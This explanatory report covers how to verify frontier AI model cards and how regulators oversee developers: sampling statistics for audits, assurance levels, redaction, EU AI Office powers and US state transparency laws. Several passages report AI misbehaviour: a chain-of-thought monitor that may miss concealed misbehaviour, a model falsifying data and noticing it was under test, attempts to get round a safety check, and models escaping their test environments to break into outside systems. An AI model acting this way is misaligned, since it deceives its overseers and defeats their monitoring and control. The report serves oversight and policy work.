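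5. Interview staff. The people who ran the tests know which results the company left out and which tests failed for technical reasons. The checker should speak to them without their managers, and ask separately whether any outside tester's finding changed the launch.

6. Let the developer correct errors. The company sees the draft and can point out factual mistakes within a fixed period. The checker keeps a record of every change it requests, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate over the conclusions.

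7. Publish the findings. The report gives the claims checked, the access obtained, the errors found and the claims that the checker could not verify.

In the simulation behind its alignment claim, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks by its own employees and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 flags in the serious categories for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. With counts this small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, assuming each flag is independent.

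There may also be a systematic error. OpenAI states that it judged misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The card also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. A checker could test this by having people examine each model's actions, rather than its chain of thought, in a random sample of unflagged tasks.

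### How many claims to check

Suppose a card has 60 claims and 6 of them are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change a reader's decision. The checker picks 10 at random. The first claim picked is sound with probability 54/60, the next with probability 53/59 if the first was sound, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 32% chance that the sample contains no wrong claim, and so a 68% chance that it contains at least one. In general, for *N* claims of which *K* are wrong, a sample of *n* finds at least one with probability

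P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a sample of 20, the probability rises to 92%.

The formula holds only if the checker recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If the checker recognises only half of them, perhaps because the company withholds some records, a sample of 20 succeeds 67% of the time, no better than a sample of 10 in which every wrong claim is recognised. Better access to records can therefore help as much as doubling the number of claims checked.

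Random sampling is also poor at finding a single important error. If one of the 60 claims is wrong, a sample of 20 has only a one-in-three chance of including it, so the supervisor should check all the most consequential claims. Even if all 20 sampled claims are sound, the checker can say with 95% confidence only that no more than six of the 60 are wrong.

A different calculation applies to reruns. Suppose a developer claims that its model solves 70% of a certain type of task, and the supervisor runs 200 such tasks. The 95% margin of error is

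1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6.4 percentage points. A result of 65% would be consistent with the claim, while 60% would be a reason to investigate. If the developer's own figure came from a different set of 200 tasks, it has a margin too, and the two results could differ by about 9 points through chance alone. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 tasks. With only 10 tasks, the size of one of the suites Irregular used on Astra, the margin would be roughly 28 points. A checker can reduce it by running each task several times, but the result may still not hold for other tasks.

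Cost is only a modest limit on the size of a rerun. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run in the Standard harness, and an auditor's salary would soon exceed that. Longer tests with many AI agents could cost much more. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise or stable enough. This would help a supervisor check more claims on a fixed budget.

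### Access and the AI Assurance Levels

Outside testers had several kinds of access to Astra. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had a near-final version for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some of its results with those of the older GPT-5.5. SecureBio received versions with and without safeguards. Four private companies that tried to get round the safeguards could see which layer had blocked each attempt. Checking Anthropic's claim about research speed would instead require access to the company, including its records of computing power, its internal decisions and its staff.

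*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor's access increases with each level.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Access | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, the best of current practice |
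| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well as its models | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Deeper than AAL-2 | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Deep enough to rule out such deception | Not yet |

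Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Depending on the level and the audit's scope, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, its training process, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and might interview staff. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need research and pilot projects before anyone can carry them out. AAL-4 is difficult because an auditor would have to know that the model under inspection is the one the company really uses, and that the company has hidden no important models or records.

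By this scale, the outside tests of Astra probably reached AAL-1 at best. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but it wrote that it might be under test in half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Checking Anthropic's research-speed claim properly would require at least AAL-2.

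The proposal has 48 authors, some of whom work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Its recommendations include checks on auditors: disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an official "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US regulator of accounting firms.

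An AAL summarises the strength of an audit, but readers also need to know how the auditor worked. *Audit Cards* proposes that evaluation reports explain who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The reports should also justify the evaluators' choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All of this could go in a section of the model card.

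The proposal's survey of 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025 scored each item from 0 to 2. Reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report that disclosed it had no outside review and explained why could get full marks for that item.

OpenAI's passage on Apollo does well by this standard on access, giving the length of the test, the version and the limits on comparison. It does not explain how OpenAI chose Apollo or whether it paid for the work. In its account of its own tests, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". The thanks may be deserved, but a reader could judge better after seeing the terms of the contract.

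### Trade secrets and hazardous detail

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Training methods are commercially valuable, and the details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, with a redacted version for the public.

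Redaction also lets a company hide embarrassing results. A supervisor could limit this by making the final decision on redactions itself, after hearing the company's objections. In the public version, it would state what kind of information was missing and whether it affected the conclusion. A statement such as "The company provided evidence for this claim and we found it sufficient" reveals no secrets and is much more useful than saying nothing.

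Hazardous detail needs stricter treatment, because even a trustworthy supervisor could have its files stolen. OpenAI withheld the methods Astra used and the names of the browser and operating system it broke into, since some systems might remain unpatched. That is sensible, but it means the public cannot check the most important evidence for the Critical designation. A supervisor could check part of that evidence without holding copies of the attacks. OpenAI reported the flaws to the organisations that maintain the software, and the supervisor could ask them in confidence whether the flaws were real, new and serious. OpenAI could publish more detail after users had installed the patches. The maintainers could not confirm that Astra had worked without human help, so the supervisor would still need the experiment logs.

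A dangerous laboratory method can't be patched like a software flaw, so its details don't become safe to publish later. OpenAI shared its detailed biological threat scenarios only with selected outside experts. A supervisor would need its own cleared specialists who could inspect such material without taking copies, and its public findings would have to be brief.

### Models that change after release

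A model card can become inaccurate without anyone having made a false statement. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. On 9 September it added warnings about the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart that it thought caused confusion. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the original runs. The change log gives neither the old scores nor the size of the error, so a reader would need a saved copy of the first version to find out what had changed. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", a new kind of always-on agent that runs on Astra and did not exist when most of the outside testers did their work.

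OpenAI also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. In September, it updated some of its alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of trying to get round one automatic safety check was 5% in the first version of the test and 7.3% in the new one, while Astra's was zero in both. Both of Sol's figures are correct, but they aren't comparable because the test changed, as with the scores from Google's old and new safety tests.

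The same model can produce different results depending on the user's level of access. The cyber results OpenAI published on 1 September came from Astra with the access it offers to approved security professionals, not from the default product. A guideline could therefore require developers to state the model version, the safeguards in force and the test date with every result, and to tell the supervisor when any of these changed.

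Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should expire automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. The auditor could name in advance the events that matter, because minor updates are so frequent that cancelling every finding after each one would leave companies permanently unaudited. For Astra, these events might be further training, a weaker cyber filter, access to the advanced functions for more users, or a serious incident. After any of these, OpenAI would have to show that the old finding still held or have the relevant tests run again.

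## The European AI Office

No authority could rule on whether Google had published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card late, but the European Union's AI Office could now decide a similar case. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act of 2024. The Act covers any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, impose fines and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn.

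### What developers must document

The Act calls a model's developer its "provider". Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, which is a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

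Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and the equipment they run on against theft and attack.

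The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has a great many users. The amount of computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount.

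The main documents go to different readers. Those marked "Code" come from a voluntary Code of Practice that most large developers have signed.

| Document | Which providers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (in the Code, the Model Documentation Form) | All, with an open-source exemption | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model | All, with an open-source exemption | Those companies |
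| Summary of training content | All | The public |
| Safety and Security Model Report (Code) | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | The AI Office; in some cases the public gets a summary |
| Serious incident report | Those whose models pose a systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The Act therefore does not require a public model card. A company could meet its EU duties without publishing anything like OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and officials in Brussels may know far more about a model than its customers do. Confidentiality helps officials check accuracy, because a company can tell them things it would cut from a public document. But it also prevents outside researchers, who found many of the problems in the Gemini and Astra cards, from helping with those checks.

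Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges for it. The Act makes no exception for releases labelled "experimental", which settles one argument from the Gemini case. Google would still have had until 2 August 2027 to comply, the deadline for models released before August 2025.

### The Code of Practice and its two forms

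Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a company reading them could not tell how much detail the Office expects. Independent experts therefore drafted the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form. It covers the model's release date, size and architecture, its intended uses and licence, how the provider trained it and on what kinds of data, and the computing power and energy involved. The form marks who is entitled to each item: the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The provider completes the form by the time the model is released but sends it to the Office only on request. The provider must keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

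The Safety and Security Model Report is closer to a frontier developer's system card. It describes the model and its behaviour, the provider's risk assessment, its safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The provider must also justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable and name the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much as Brundage and colleagues proposed for audit findings. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

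Signatories send the Office this report by the time the model reaches the market, without waiting for a request. Only national security law justifies redactions. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version on time. Google's first Gemini card came 16 working days after the release, so it would have missed even the extended deadline. Providers publish a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

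Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance until the EU adopts formal technical standards, but only those standards will create a legal presumption of compliance. Providers that do not sign must show in another way that they meet the same duties. The Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, since the Office will know less about their methods. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines.

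*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must meet the transparency and copyright duties by other means.

### From a request to a recall

The mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

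Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk even if the provider's paperwork is in order. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, sets out the kinds of access the Commission may demand. These include access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

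The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests, since the provider could otherwise learn what the Office was testing and adjust the model to do well. OpenAI set the terms for Apollo Research's tests of Astra, but the Commission would set the terms for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Office can inspect premises and interview people for AI systems that it supervises directly, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model, according to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq. Surprisingly, Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, give it no such power. An official checking a developer's account of how it decided to release a model would have to ask for documents and written answers, and could not insist on speaking to the staff who ran the tests.

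The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably unavoidable, because many people able to test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that makes one. A provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection proves correct.

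The power to test matters because otherwise the Office depends on evidence that the provider has written. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show how a seller can look responsible while doing little to reduce harm. The seller's expected penalty is

λF × q × (p + Δ)

where λF is the scale of penalties, *q* is the chance of harm, *p* is the chance that the seller's disclosures and its customers' monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ is the added exposure from independent audits. The seller's best choice is to disclose exactly as much as customers require and no more. It then spends on safety according to how likely it is that evidence of harm will come out.

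In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing. When customers find it hard to switch to a competitor and there are no independent audits, the seller reduces it only to 37%. Easier switching brings it to 27%, and adding strong audits brings it to zero. The parameters are illustrative, so the percentages are not estimates for any real company. Still, the reasoning suggests that the threat of a large fine will have little effect if the Office never tests a model.

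After finding a problem, the Commission can request three kinds of measures under Article 93. It can tell a provider to comply with the documentation duties in Article 53. It can order safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate, but Article 93 doesn't always require the Commission to use them in order. If the provider offers safeguards during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

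In an emergency, the Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act contain no comparable provision. A provider might therefore argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act does not grant.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €900 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a measure. It has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must then send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence.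 The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. That pace may suit a copyright dispute, but the company may have replaced the model several times before the process ends.

### Must a provider answer a "simple request"?

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first letters to providers were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is one that a company may decline to answer, although the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company has to answer.

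The AI Act makes the same distinction, but in its rules on AI systems. Under Article 75a, which lawmakers added in 2026, the Office may use certain powers "by simple request or by decision", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article. Under a draft of the amendment, companies did not have to answer a simple request but could be fined for distorted data, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported. Mondaq describes the rules for AI systems similarly.

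Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, whether or not the request takes the form of a decision. On the wording of the Act, a model provider therefore has to answer even a letter headed "simple request". Some press accounts, including Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, nevertheless apply the distinction to models.

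A provider fined for not answering a request could still argue in court that the Commission had taken the title from other EU laws, under which answering is voluntary. The Commission could avoid this dispute by making important requests in a formal decision, as its procedural rules already provide when it demands access to a model.

### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, on either 24 August 2026 (Mätzler) or 29 August (Mondaq). The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and was well placed to know when the requests arrived, and because 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may be that of the first public reports, or the Office may have sent the requests in batches.

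One set of letters concerned safety and security, covering how providers protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor the models' use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set concerned copyright and requested the missing summaries of training content. According to Mondaq, the copyright letters went to more than 30 companies, none of which had published a detailed summary or joined informal talks with the Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) and the Swiss news site cash.ch give the same figure for all the requests combined.

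The copyright requests were a sensible place to start, because a small team can check remotely whether dozens of companies have published a summary. The safety questions are harder to use, since a provider can describe its monitoring at length without the Office learning whether it works.

In mid-September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. It later demanded detailed information from both, after each had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to a Euronews report that Hardwareluxx summarises, the Commission found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of model use. The public does not know whether these demands were simple requests or formal decisions.

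The Commission's language became tougher at the same time. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports. He confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki, but would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Code sets deadlines for such reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company met them unless the Office discloses the date.

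Hardwareluxx reported that by October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, formal evaluation or order to restrict a model by early December, so the Office has not yet publicly judged a Model Report. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, and the lack of a decision is weak evidence of how strict the Office will be.

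### Does the Act cover incidents during testing?

The demands on OpenAI and Anthropic raised a legal question because the models had escaped during the companies' own tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Its recital 97, an explanatory passage quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), also excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities".

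Hardwareluxx reports that legal specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable to the incidents. Their reading is sensible, because tests exist to reveal dangerous behaviour, and a developer that risked a fine for what a test revealed might run fewer of them. The exception for real-world conditions also fits poorly, since it is meant for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these models got out by accident.

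A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The Act offers some support for this view. Recital 97 says that a provider must still comply once it releases a model after research and development. Article 55 requires providers to test models and protect them against attack, so one model's escape from its test environment is relevant evidence about the company's security for its other models.

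Some internal use may count as release as well. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used only in a company's internal processes, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. This would help the Commission if a company had used an unreleased model in its business. It is less relevant to a model that was only being evaluated.

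The Commission can ask both companies for information without first winning this argument, because they offer models in the EU and Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess whether they comply. The argument will matter if the Commission tries to fine one of them for the escape itself. The Court of Justice would then probably have to decide how far a test can go wrong before it no longer counts as only a test.

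### An enforcer inside the Commission

The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Office has no board of its own, and the Act gives its head no fixed term or protection from removal. The EU budget pays for it, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it supervises. The commissioners, who are politicians, make the final decision on a fine or a recall.

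The Commission also wants Europe to build and use more AI. In its AI Act FAQ, it promises an "innovation friendly implementation" in line with its strategies for promoting the technology. Virkkunen's portfolio combines technological sovereignty with security. These aims can conflict when a strict decision would deprive European businesses of a useful model or burden a European developer. They don't always favour leniency, because a Commission that wants Europe to rely less on American technology might be accused of treating American companies harshly.

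Pressure from Washington could matter more than pressure from industry. Shortly before the new powers took effect, the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, and President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use the AI Act "with confidence and resolve". An independent agency would still face such threats, but its decisions would be further removed from the people who negotiate over tariffs.

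Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, also criticised the Office's size. She told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research that judged the Office and its scientific panel too poorly resourced for the evidence they have to gather.

A Commission official replied with fuller figures. The Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Touzet's number matches the compliance team alone. Adding the safety team gives 72, about half of the Office. That is still a small group to read the reports of every large developer, follow up more than 30 requests and prepare for court cases against companies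 with far bigger legal departments. Her advice to concentrate on a few companies would be sound even with the extra posts.

The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which can alert it to systemic risks. The panel cannot send a provider a request for information itself, but it can ask the Office to send one. The Office decides whether the request is justified, under the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance*. In the summer of 2026 the Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His task covers model testing and evaluation as well as "innovation and adoption", so the post serves both of the Commission's aims. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen.

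Information also reaches the Office through three channels, of which only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes the tool, which the Commission launched in November 2025 for employees, contractors and others with a professional link to a provider. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so anyone who reported a problem before then took a greater risk. Because the Office cannot compel interviews about a model, insiders may be its best way to learn what a company left out of its report.

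Companies that build products on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55. Members of the public and campaign groups have a separate complaint tool, but it covers AI systems, not the models underneath. PauseAI, for example, could use it to complain about the Gemini app, but would have no formal channel to complain that Google's documentation of the Gemini model was late or incomplete, unless a company building on the model or someone with a professional link to Google raised the matter.

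## The transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois

The European AI Office gets most of its evidence in confidence, whereas three US states require developers to publish theirs. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of SB 315's main duties begin a year later. All three laws make a basic model card a legal requirement. They differ mostly in who reads the documents and what that reader can do about a bad one.

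California's legislators first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its successor, SB 53, a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final version, closer to California's law, in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as having the same basic template.

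### What developers must publish

In all three laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries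 of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

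A company can include all these disclosures in its model card, but a few pages could be enough to satisfy the laws. Most of what OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra was optional under them. The laws do not require coding scores, a description of the training data, or results on bias, which the original model card was designed to report.

Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks and comply with them. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and reports, but the wording differs slightly. A Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A New York official could use this wording to object to the vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks.

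Illinois requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. Software could then find missing items in every report within seconds, though boilerplate text would still pass this check.

These definitions would have narrowed the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro but not quite ended it. Under them, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google said its aim was to collect feedback, which sounds like evaluation, but a company that opens a model to all its free users would struggle to persuade a court that evaluation was its main purpose.

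All three states ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as transparency reports, but only on these subjects. It probably would not cover Anthropic's mistaken account of the puzzles it had used in training, or a misleading comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores. Consumer or securities fraud laws might still apply.

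The main fines apply only to large developers, so a company with revenue below $500 million could release a frontier model without publishing the required report and owe nothing under these provisions. An attorney general would have to find another law to use against it.

### Who receives the documents

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives confidential risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the financial regulator | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
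| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| General power to write rules under the law | No | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
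| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California, no official has the job of reading transparency reports. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, usually every three months, large developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. SB 53 gives the office no power to ask for more. The office can write rules only to let developers follow an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions need updating.

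California's attorney general can sue over a missing or false report, but the only penalty under SB 53 is a fine. The law gives no one the power to order a correction, test a model or take one off the market. Much of the enforcement therefore depends on employees reporting problems. California protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Illinois has similar protection, but New York's Act has none.

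### New York's register

New York originally planned to give its attorney general access to companies' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law instead gave oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the state has named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

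The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the law's running costs. The statement lists the company's name, offices, main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Registration opened in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January.

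The rule bars unregistered companies from operating, but the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the costs. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would enforce the rule.

The register lists only companies, as does the one Illinois has created. DIGIT will know whom to call at each developer, but it will not learn from the filing which frontier models the company has released or whether each has a report. A model registry would list every frontier model with its versions, release dates and documents, so checking that each model has a report would be almost automatic.

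DIGIT could probably fill this gap, because it has the widest rule-making power of any office in the three states. The Act lets it consider new reporting and publication requirements that help safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, EIN Presswire's copy of the governor's announcement, says the office would "assess large frontier developers". But the Act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company, interview staff or test a model, so it may have to base its assessments mostly on paperwork.

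Two bills by Andrew Gounardes, the state senator behind the RAISE Act, would go further. According to New York State Senate records, one would have DIGIT set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. This would be the first check in any of these laws on whether a framework is adequate, since a developer can currently adopt a weak framework and fully comply with it. The other bill, S10373, would bring in outsiders to verify compliance (New York State Senate, 2026). The Senate sent both bills to its technology committee.

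DIGIT is still small. In September Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) describes him as the office's first full-time hire. Staff of the financial regulator were already working on the law, and more hires were planned. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for implementation, covering both computer systems and staff, and that Gilman was previously general counsel of a compliance software company. That experience will be useful for checking filings, but the office will need people with different expertise to check claims about a model's ability to design pathogens.

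### The Illinois audit

Illinois tries to solve the problem of expertise by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no equivalent in California's or New York's law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move beyond documents that developers write about themselves.

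The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The company may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on company premises, and may forbid notes and copies. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The report also lists the audit staff, their conflicts of interest, the method and the kinds of information they examined, much as *Audit Cards* recommends for evaluation reports.

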